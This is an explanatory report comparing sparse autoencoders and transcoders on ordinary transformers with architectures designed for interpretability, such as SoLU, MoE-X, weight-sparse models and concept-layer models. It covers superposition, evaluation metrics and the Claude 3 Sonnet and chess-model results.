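# Do sparse autoencoders make ordinary transformers as interpretable as architectures designed for interpretability?

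## What is being compared, and what "interpretable" means here

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs by examining their internal activity. Researchers take two approaches with language models. Some train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activity of a finished model. The SAE rewrites that activity as a short list of active features, many of which people can understand. This method is post-hoc, meaning it leaves the original model unchanged. Other researchers constrain the language model's structure or training so that its own parts are understandable. A model designed this way needs its own training run and is often less capable, so it matters whether SAEs already provide most of the interpretability that a redesign would.

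SAEs have a longer record on large models than architectures designed for interpretability do. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces that record from 2022 and 2023, when researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic tried to explain models neuron by neuron and found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In late 2023, SAEs applied to small transformers produced units that more often responded to a single thing. In 2024, Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied them to GPT-4. The language models designed for interpretability that are most relevant to this comparison date from 2025 and 2026.

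### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as a pair of additions. Without the indices for layer and position, these are

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

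Each attention head, written $\text{attn}_h$, brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Every head and MLP reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it.

An MLP consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by the activation, back to the stream. (The word "activation" also serves for a whole vector of such numbers at some point in the model.)

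After the last layer, the model computes a logit for every token $y$ in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector $h$ with a stored vector $W_y$, so $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. An ordinary, or dense, transformer is trained on this loss with no constraint meant to make it interpretable.

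### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Individual neurons are mostly hard to interpret, even though they seem the obvious unit to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. Knowing that a polysemantic neuron is active tells you little about the input, and each weight leading into or out of it serves several purposes.

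The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A model that has to represent more features than that can give them overlapping directions, but then reading off one feature picks up a little of the others. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, note that this interference is worth accepting only when features are rarely active. Features for individual languages fit this condition well, since a passage is seldom in Arabic and Korean at once. In the model Bricken and colleagues studied, the neuron that best tracked Arabic script fired on a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic a small fraction of the total. Superposition remains a hypothesis, though, and a neuron can be polysemantic without it.

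### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis holds, the features are still there as directions, and the fact that few are active at a time gives an algorithm something to work with. An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ from a chosen point in the model and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

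The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$. Each entry is a latent. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A latent is meant to capture a feature, which here means a property of the input that the model represents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons. In one successful case, a latent is active mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active.

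Training adjusts the SAE's weights, while the language model's own weights stay fixed, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The squared distance penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term adds up the latents' activations, so it penalizes using many latents. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

A toy SAE with two input dimensions and three latents could have the evenly spaced directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Its encoder uses the same directions and has no biases. For the activation $x = (2, 0.2)$, the three dot products are 2, −0.83 and −1.17. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so $z = (2, 0, 0)$ and $\hat{x} = (2, 0)$. The error term is the part the SAE missed, $(0, 0.2)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24$. Lowering the active latent from 2 to 1.95 would reduce the loss to 0.2375, even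 though the reconstruction gets worse. The sparsity penalty pulls every active latent toward zero in this way.

Now let two features be active together, the first at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, so that $x = (1.5, 0.87)$. The dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE reports only the first feature, at the wrong strength, and the second is left in the error term, although $z = (2, 1, 0)$ would have rebuilt the activation exactly. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where directions can overlap far less than these three do, but there is still a gap between what a quick encoder finds and what a slower search would find. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) list this gap as a separate source of failure in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies. Bricken and colleagues accepted a weak method partly because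 they worried that a stronger one might recover features that the model itself cannot read.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a budget. Their TopK encoder,

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big),$$

keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. With $k = 1$, the active latent in the first toy case stays at 2. The method ends the drag toward zero and lets researchers choose directly how many latents are active. The team used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

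Neither version of the loss depends on what the later layers do with $x$. Bricken and colleagues count this as a strength, because a latent's effect on the model's output can then serve as an independent check on the latent. It also means that training does not require a latent to be something the model uses.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is built like an SAE and differs in its target. An SAE receives an activation and has to reproduce that same activation. A transcoder receives the input to an MLP and has to reproduce the MLP's output:

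$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

An SAE therefore describes what is present at one point in the model, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation and can replace it. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders for tracing connections between latents. One SAE latent influences another across an MLP through many neurons, each switching on or off with the input, so a researcher can measure the influence on a given sentence but not in general. The direct contribution of one transcoder latent to another in a later layer is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its output direction with the later latent's input direction, and this dot product is the same for every input.

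### Architectures designed to be readable

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey from that year's ACL conference on computational linguistics, uses a causal test: a method is intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the critical path of computation, so that modifying them directly changes the model's output. An SAE normally fails this test because the model runs identically without it. Splicing the SAE in permanently would put its latents on the path, but the result would be a different model, without the information in the error term. The test only checks whether parts lie on the path, as every neuron in an ordinary transformer does, so researchers still have to show that a designed model's parts are readable.

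Architectures designed for interpretability differ in what they constrain. Some limit the activations. In the main model that *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains on children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active on a token. Others limit the weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trains models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has very few connections. A third kind splits the MLP into many experts, and a router picks a few for each token. MoE-X, one such design, also uses ReLU inside the experts to keep their activity sparse.

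In models with labelled concept layers, people name the concepts before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one such language model, Steerling-8B. The team first annotated its training text with a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, and placed a layer of these concepts just before the output. Program-like designs go furthest, and the extreme case is a compiled transformer, whose weights a compiler generates from a human-written program. Among trained networks, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network comes close to this. It is built from functions of one variable, which a reader can plot and sometimes simplify into a formula. The ACL survey reports that these networks need a lot of computation, train unstably, and perform worse than standard MLPs as they grow.

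Intrinsic and post-hoc methods overlap. Many concept-layer models let some information bypass the concepts through a side channel to preserve performance. The survey classifies these models as intrinsic despite some loss of fidelity. CoCoMix, which the survey also covers, takes its concepts from an SAE and trains a new model to predict them along with the next token.

### Four senses of "interpretable"

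"As interpretable" can mean at least four things, and an SAE could match a model designed for interpretability on one but not another.

The most familiar sense of "interpretable" is having *readable units*, which means that someone can say in words what makes a unit active, and the description holds up on new text. SAE latents often meet this standard, but with odd exceptions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, describes a failure called absorption, in which a latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of the right tokens but miss an arbitrary 5% because more specific latents fire on those instead.

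*Readable computation between units* means that a person can follow how earlier units give rise to later ones, in steps they can check. This requires more than good labels for many latents.

*Coverage* is the share of the model's behaviour that the explanation accounts for. An SAE loses coverage through its error term, and a concept-layer model loses it through its side channel, if it has one.

The last sense is the ability to *predict and change behaviour*, which means predicting what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs, or editing a unit and getting the intended effect and little else. Success here is weaker evidence for the other senses than it seems. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case from Makelov and others (2024) in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a normally dormant pathway, so the explanation suggested by the edit's success was wrong. They also stress that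 replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction discards the error term, so careful experimenters add only the change to the original activation, $x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$.

Other papers divide the subject differently. In a good decomposition, according to Bricken and colleagues, people can interpret when the features are active and what effects they have downstream, and the features explain a significant portion of the layer's function. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate semantic interpretability, mechanistic faithfulness and behavioural utility, and add recoverability, which is whether a method finds the true features when those are known. They warn that none of these implies the others. Recoverability is a property of the method more than of the explanation, and this report treats it as evidence about the units.

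### How researchers measure it

For readable units the usual measure is an automated interpretability score, or AutoInterp. A language model reads passages on which a unit is active and writes a description. A judge, also a language model, then uses only the description to predict the unit's activity on fresh passages. In the original version, which Cunningham and colleagues used, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The common version now is a yes-or-no task. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes it as

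$$\text{AutoInterp} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m],$$

the fraction of $M$ passages on which the judge's prediction $\hat{y}_m$ matches the truth $y_m$. Korznikov and colleagues score each of 100 neurons on 20 passages, half of them active and half silent, so that guessing gives 0.5.

A description can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues, working on the GPT-4 autoencoder, cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" covers every case where the feature fires and many where it does not, yet it scored well on the original measure. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices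 affected the scores more than the SAE architecture did, on all four metrics and both models tested. For the yes-or-no score on the larger model, the corpus accounted for 50% of the variance and the architecture for 11%. The differences between SAEs were small, and the much wider gap between a dense neuron and a good latent may well remain if the same pipeline scores both.

Explained variance measures how much of an activation the reconstruction keeps:

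$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and the sums run over many tokens. A value of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives 0. The measure treats every direction in proportion to its size, whereas the model may depend heavily on a small one.

Researchers therefore also splice the reconstruction into the running model and see how far its predictions suffer. SAEBench defines the loss recovered as

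$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

with $H_{\text{orig}}$ the loss of the intact model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero. The choice of $H_0$ flatters the result. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 with the SAE and to 12 with zeros. The score is 98%, although an increase of 0.2 can undo a large part of a model's training. Something close to this happened with GPT-4. The 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2%, and the model running on its reconstructions predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. That second figure is the more informative one for coverage.

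Karvonen and colleagues trained and tested over 200 SAEs and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks.

For computation between units, the main measure is circuit size. A circuit is a set of model parts and connections that together produce a given behaviour, and its size means something only at a fixed level of faithfulness, since a smaller circuit is always available to anyone who will accept a worse imitation of the model. In the weight-sparse study, Gao and colleagues count edges, that is, nonzero weights between individual neurons and channels. For each of 20 small Python-completion tasks they freeze as many units as they can at their average activation while keeping the task loss at 0.15, and count the edges that remain. Korznikov and colleagues count neurons instead. They define

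$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}},$$

where $P_{\text{full}}$ is the intact model's probability for its predicted token, $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with all neurons outside the circuit at zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with only the circuit's own neurons at zero. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness $F$ of 1 and a completeness $C$ of 0, and the target in practice is $F \geq 0.95$. Twelve neurons and twelve edges are different amounts of explanation. A circuit of twelve SAE latents is different again, because each latent may be a blend of very many neurons.

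On any measure of interpretability, a weak model may score better simply because it does less. A fair comparison is therefore loss-matched, meaning that the two models predict equally well.

### The claim and its denial

In its strongest form, the case for SAEs is that an ordinary transformer already holds the readable features that a designed one would expose. An SAE or a transcoder can extract them after training without reducing the model's capability, so a redesign has little to add. Cunningham and colleagues come close to this position when they conclude that a scalable, unsupervised method can resolve superposition. Bricken and colleagues also come close. They tried to build models without superposition and gave up, and that attempt led to Anthropic's 2023 argument for decomposing a trained model instead of redesigning it. Neither group makes the full claim, and Bricken and colleagues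 are explicitly agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

The opposing view is that the features an SAE finds may not be parts of the model at all. Its firmest advocates are at Guide Labs, the company that built Steerling-8B and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Madsen and colleagues argue that a sparse feature can reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the computation, because ordinary training does not require the variables people want to read to be the ones that produce the prediction. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* says more bluntly that post-hoc methods "steer fragile artifacts" and look for controllable concepts in a model that may never have had them.

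In OpenAI's weight-sparse study, Gao and colleagues make the milder claim that circuits traced through learned features may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's true mechanisms. Leo Gao is first author of both that study and the one that fitted an SAE to GPT-4, so the two camps overlap. They disagree about whether an ordinary model computes with the kind of features SAEs look for. Better SAEs will close the gap if it does and today's SAEs miss some of those features, but they won't help if it doesn't.

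## Anthropic's 2023 argument for decomposing a trained model instead of redesigning it

Anthropic's researchers did not at first favour decomposition. In 2022, after studying superposition in small artificial networks, they described three ways to obtain readable features. The first was to build models in which superposition never arises, perhaps by encouraging sparse activations. The second was to accept superposition and search a trained model for the directions that its features occupy, as an SAE does. The third was to reduce superposition during training and decompose what remains. Bricken and colleagues explored all three over the following year. The first approach had seemed to them the "cleanest" basis for later analysis. They expected it to reduce performance a lot, but thought that even a weak model with readable neurons would be very useful for research.

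### Early attempts at cleaner neurons

They had some grounds for optimism. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had already made neurons easier to read by changing little more than the activation function. Their replacement, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value across the layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x).$$

Large values suppress small ones, so $(4, 1, 4, 1)$ becomes roughly $(2, 0, 2, 0)$. A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly, such as $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors features that line up with single neurons.

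Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team closed this gap by following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size. Models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest having about 50 billion parameters, then performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

To measure interpretability, some of the authors spent one to two minutes on each of 60 neurons per model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons met this standard. The team had previously made almost no progress on early layers, but in the SoLU models they found early-layer neurons for the word "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans. At 64 layers, the gap shrank, with 42%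 of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary neurons marked as interpretable.

The LayerNorm also complicates the result, because it can enlarge features spread over many neurons after SoLU has shrunk them. This probably explains part of the recovered performance. One author informally checked the LayerNorm's effect on a neuron for "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Weak activations were much more often unrelated to either word after the LayerNorm than before it. The evaluators had rated the values before the LayerNorm, but the rest of the model uses the values after it.

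Elhage and colleagues later warned that ratings based on strong activations are a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. Bricken and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some neurons more interpretable while making others less so.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, got cleaner results on artificial tasks in which they knew every feature. In the main task, they compressed 512 features, each present in one input out of 64, into 64 numbers. They then trained a small network, usually with 1,024 neurons, to recover the features. They called a neuron monosemantic if its response to one feature made up more than 99.9% of its summed responses to all features.

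Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron. Initializing the neurons with a negative bias, so that weak interference doesn't activate them, produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate. These networks still had about 65 very polysemantic neurons, roughly one per input dimension.

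Networks started with a negative bias had a slightly lower loss than the others when neurons outnumbered features, but a slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that networks become polysemantic when they have too few neurons for the task. According to Bricken and colleagues, later work on more realistic tasks suggested that the tie in loss was specific to the original task.

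### One neuron and four features

Bricken and colleagues also trained language models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, which represents features by combinations of active neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives other causes of polysemanticity, such as features whose directions are perpendicular to each other but do not line up with single neurons.

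The team's explanation is based on the loss function. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which either fires or does not, and the text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each determines the next token. Without the neuron, the best the model can do is give each token a probability of 1/4, for a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time. Otherwise it has to divide its prediction among three tokens, so the average loss is

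$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model can always narrow the choice to two tokens:

$$\tfrac12 \ln 2 + \tfrac12 \ln 2 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it. It splits the possibilities in half and therefore provides more information about the next token, whether or not A and B have anything in common. More generally, if the neuron fires for $k$ of $N$ such features, the loss is

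$$L(k) = \frac{k}{N}\ln k + \frac{N-k}{N}\ln(N-k),$$

which is lowest at $k = N/2$. The advantage grows with the number of features. With 100 of them, a neuron for one feature lowers the loss by only 0.06, while a neuron that fires for 50 unrelated features lowers it by 0.69.

Squared error does not create the same pressure. Write the correct answer as a list with a 1 for the right token and 0 for the others, and measure the squared distance between this list and the predicted probabilities. A neuron for A alone gives no error when A is present. Otherwise the model predicts 1/3 for each of three tokens, and the average error is

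$$\tfrac34\left[\left(\tfrac23\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac13\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac13\right)^2\right] = \tfrac12.$$

With a neuron for A and B, the squared error is always $\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac12$, the same as the monosemantic neuron's average. If A instead makes up 34% of cases and the others 22% each, the monosemantic neuron has the lower squared error (0.44 against 0.49), but the polysemantic one still has the lower cross-entropy (0.68 against 0.73).

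An SAE is trained on squared error, so its training lacks this incentive to merge features. Lacking the incentive is not enough to make its latents monosemantic, though. That also depends on the sparsity penalty and the large number of latents, and the penalty can itself cause distortions such as absorption. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues were also trained on squared error, which helps to explain why they could become monosemantic without a higher loss. Language models are trained on cross-entropy, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not make them fully monosemantic and called the whole approach "fundamentally non-viable".

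### How far the argument reaches

The example depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, one each for A, B and C, the toy model can identify every feature, since D must be present when none of them fires. This brings the loss to zero without any polysemantic neurons. Two neurons can also bring the loss to zero, but only if each fires for two features. So merging features lowers the loss only when the model has too few neurons to identify them all otherwise.

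Real text probably has more features than any practical layer has neurons, so widening a layer reduces the shortage but doesn't end it. Still, allowing only one active neuron is an extreme restriction, because a layer of 512 neurons can then distinguish only 512 situations. With 8 of 8,192 neurons active, as in the main Sparse Transformer, about $5 \times 10^{26}$ combinations are possible. The number of combinations is then no longer a practical limit, but allowing combinations also makes superposition possible again. The toy example doesn't show how readable the neurons in such a layer will be. A wider layer also requires more computation, unless the model skips most neurons on each token, as MoE-X does.

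Weight sparsity also changes the problem because the toy example doesn't limit connections. A neuron that fires for both A and B needs input from the signals for both, and a tight limit on nonzero weights, as in weight-sparse transformers, discourages the extra connection. Jermyn and colleagues tried a simple version, fixing a random set of connections before training, and found that even modest sparsity raised the loss considerably. This suggests that weight sparsity can hurt performance, but it is weak evidence about models that learn which connections to keep.

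Models with labelled concepts are trained on more than cross-entropy. Merging A and B lowers the toy model's loss by 0.13. If its designers add a penalty for firing on B that averages more than 0.13, the monosemantic neuron has the lower total loss. The model then predicts slightly less well but is easier to read. The argument therefore does not show that monosemantic units are impossible in models trained this way, although the penalty only helps with concepts that someone has labelled.

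Even where the argument holds, a designed model that is not fully monosemantic could be more readable than an SAE. Bricken and colleagues do not believe their own latents are completely monosemantic either, and suspect that some polysemanticity remains in weak activations. They published no readability scores for their models with one active neuron, so their experiments do not show which approach comes closer to full monosemanticity.

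### The evidence for decomposition

"Towards Monosemanticity" compared SAE latents with the neurons of an ordinary one-layer transformer. The transformer's MLP had 512 neurons, and most of the analysis used an SAE with 4,096 latents. The team set aside 460 of these latents because they never or almost never fired.

One author rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, which avoids a weakness of the SoLU ratings. His scores, out of 14, reflected how confident and specific his explanation was and how well it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the unit made more likely. Across 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not form even a hypothesis about the typical neuron. About a third of ordinary neurons had passed the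 more lenient SoLU test, so the result depends heavily on the standard used. Latents also did better in an automated test, in which Claude used descriptions of what activates a unit to guess which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, with chance at 50%.

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the latents reflect something the transformer learned, since these scores alone would not show that. They trained an SAE on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the rest. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point. The typical latent in the original had a correlation of 0.72 with the closest latent in the second, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

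The SAE also found features that the researchers had not expected. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did, and one of those responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. Few people would put that on a list of concepts before training a model, so here an SAE has an advantage over a labelled concept layer. The example also shows that the features researchers find depend partly on how many latents they choose.

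The SAE with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the MLP's reduction in loss. One with 131,072 latents, or 256 per neuron, recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of features that each contribute very little, so the remainder may be disproportionately hard to explain.

In a comment published with the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported that the core results held up on another one-layer model. Only 4% of his latents corresponded well to a single neuron, and 92% were spread over many, so the SAE was not just recovering neurons that were already interpretable. However, more than half of the latents were extremely rare, and almost all of these detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

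This is good evidence that an SAE can improve on the neurons from ordinary training, but it doesn't show how latents compare with neurons designed to be readable. Neurons with low individual ratings may also still be useful for tracing computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats a case study from earlier transcoder work, but with the model's own neurons, and gets similar results.

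### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

The one-layer transformer was far simpler than any model in commercial use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

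Many latents responded to abstract properties. One was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on a typo in English prose. It was also active on other programming errors, such as division by zero. When the team set it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that correct code would have produced. Another latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

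At this scale, latents were again significantly more interpretable than ordinary neurons, based on automated scoring of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons. Most latents also did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of a random sample, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

Coverage was much less impressive. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Rare concepts were the most likely to lack a latent. Templeton and colleagues estimated from the pattern across SAE sizes that an SAE would need around a billion working latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The largest SAE had roughly 12 million working latents, because about 65% of its latents were dead. The reconstruction may still contain information about a borough that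 has no latent of its own, since several broader latents can together pick it out.

The team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. With the methods they had, finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training the model. This weakens one of the main practical arguments for SAEs, because training a model designed for interpretability might take less computation than fully decomposing an ordinary one. For someone interested in a limited set of common features, an SAE may still be the better choice.

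Templeton and colleagues also had no direct way to tell whether the latents were the right ones. They used reconstruction and sparsity as proxies, and knew no principled way to trade one off against the other. Some features may also be spread across several layers. An SAE on the residual stream can capture what earlier layers contribute to a feature, but it misses any part that later layers add.

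The model's weights pose a further problem, because they can connect two features with overlapping directions even if the connection serves no purpose. Templeton and colleagues worried that these interference weights would make circuits hard to understand. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call them a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general and not just on one example. Better SAEs would not remove interference weights, because they are part of the model. A model whose features did not overlap would avoid them, so researchers still have a reason to try to build one.

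## MoE-X against GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder

A mixture of experts is one way to widen a layer without running all its neurons on every token, and many large language models already use this design for efficiency. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) compared their version, MoE-X, with an SAE trained on GPT-2, an ordinary transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. They claim in the abstract that MoE-X surpasses even SAE-based approaches in interpretability.

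### A mixture of experts as one wide MLP

A mixture-of-experts layer has $M$ MLPs, called experts, in place of one. For each token, a router scores the experts, keeps the $k$ with the highest scores, and turns those scores into weights $\omega_j$ that add up to 1. The other experts get a weight of zero and don't run. If $z^{(j)}$ lists the neuron activations of expert $j$ and $W^{(j)}$ holds its output weights, the layer's output is

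$$\hat{y} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \omega_j W^{(j)} z^{(j)} = \big[\,W^{(1)} \cdots W^{(M)}\,\big] \begin{bmatrix} \omega_1 z^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ \omega_M z^{(M)} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The right-hand side has the form of a single MLP, with one long list of activations and one wide output matrix. The main chess model has 8 experts of 2,048 neurons each, which together form a layer of 16,384 neurons. The router picks two experts for each token, so at most 4,096 neurons can be active on a token.

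GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, leaves almost every neuron in the chosen experts at least slightly active. MoE-X uses ReLU instead, which cut the average number of nonzero activations from about 4,091 to about 166.

MoE-X also changes the router. An ordinary router learns only to improve prediction, while this one picks the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. Running all the experts to find out would defeat the purpose, so the router makes an estimate from their weights. It treats the weights as draws from normal distributions. The input to each neuron in expert $j$ is then also normally distributed, with some mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ that depend on the token. The expected number of active neurons, out of $D$ in the expert, is

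$$D \cdot \Phi(\mu_j / \sigma_j),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 predicts about 325 active neurons and a ratio of −2 predicts about 47, so the router would prefer an expert with the lower ratio. Training also adjusts the experts' weights through this estimate, which makes the favoured experts sparser still. With ReLU experts and an ordinary router, about 313 neurons were active.

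### Chess as a test with known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the features a language model should represent, but part of one is easy to write for chess. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used such a list to test SAEs in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. It contains 768 board properties, one for each of the 12 types of piece on each of the 64 squares. Their model learned from 16 million human games written as text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Its training data included no boards, but it predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time, which suggests that it tracks the position.

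The coverage score measures how well single units detect these properties. (It is narrower than coverage in the sense of how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for.) Suppose a unit is active in 80 positions, 60 of which have a white knight on f3, and the data contain 100 positions with a white knight there. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. The F1 score combines the two:

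$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 0.75 \cdot 0.6}{0.75 + 0.6} \approx 0.67.$$

The coverage score takes the best F1 that any unit achieves for each property and averages over all the properties.

The reconstruction score measures how well the units jointly recover the board. A unit counts as evidence for a property only if its precision for that property is at least 0.95. If any such unit is active, the method predicts that the property is present, and the score is the F1 of the predicted board against the real one. A unit that detects a common arrangement of several pieces may have low recall for each piece and so add little to coverage, but it can still improve reconstruction.

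The best SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained reached 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on reconstruction. SAEs trained on a copy of the model with random weights reached 0.11 and 0.01. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained with the correct labels, reached 0.98 on both. The activations therefore contain nearly all the information about the board, but the SAEs isolate only part of it. Both scores count only the concepts that the researchers listed, so an interpretable unit for any other concept doesn't raise them.

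### The chess results

Yang and colleagues first tested ordinary transformers of different widths. A model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP had a coverage of 0.53, while a narrower model with 2,048 neurons in each MLP reached 0.45 with an SAE of 4,096 latents. Neither is a mixture of experts, so the result is evidence that width helps, not evidence for MoE-X in particular.

Yang and colleagues describe the wide model and the narrow model with an SAE as similar in total parameters. Based on the weight matrices, the wide model has about 75 million parameters, the narrow model has 25 million and an SAE at one layer has 4 million. The totals are close only if every layer has its own SAE, which brings the narrow model to about 59 million, but the test examines a single layer.

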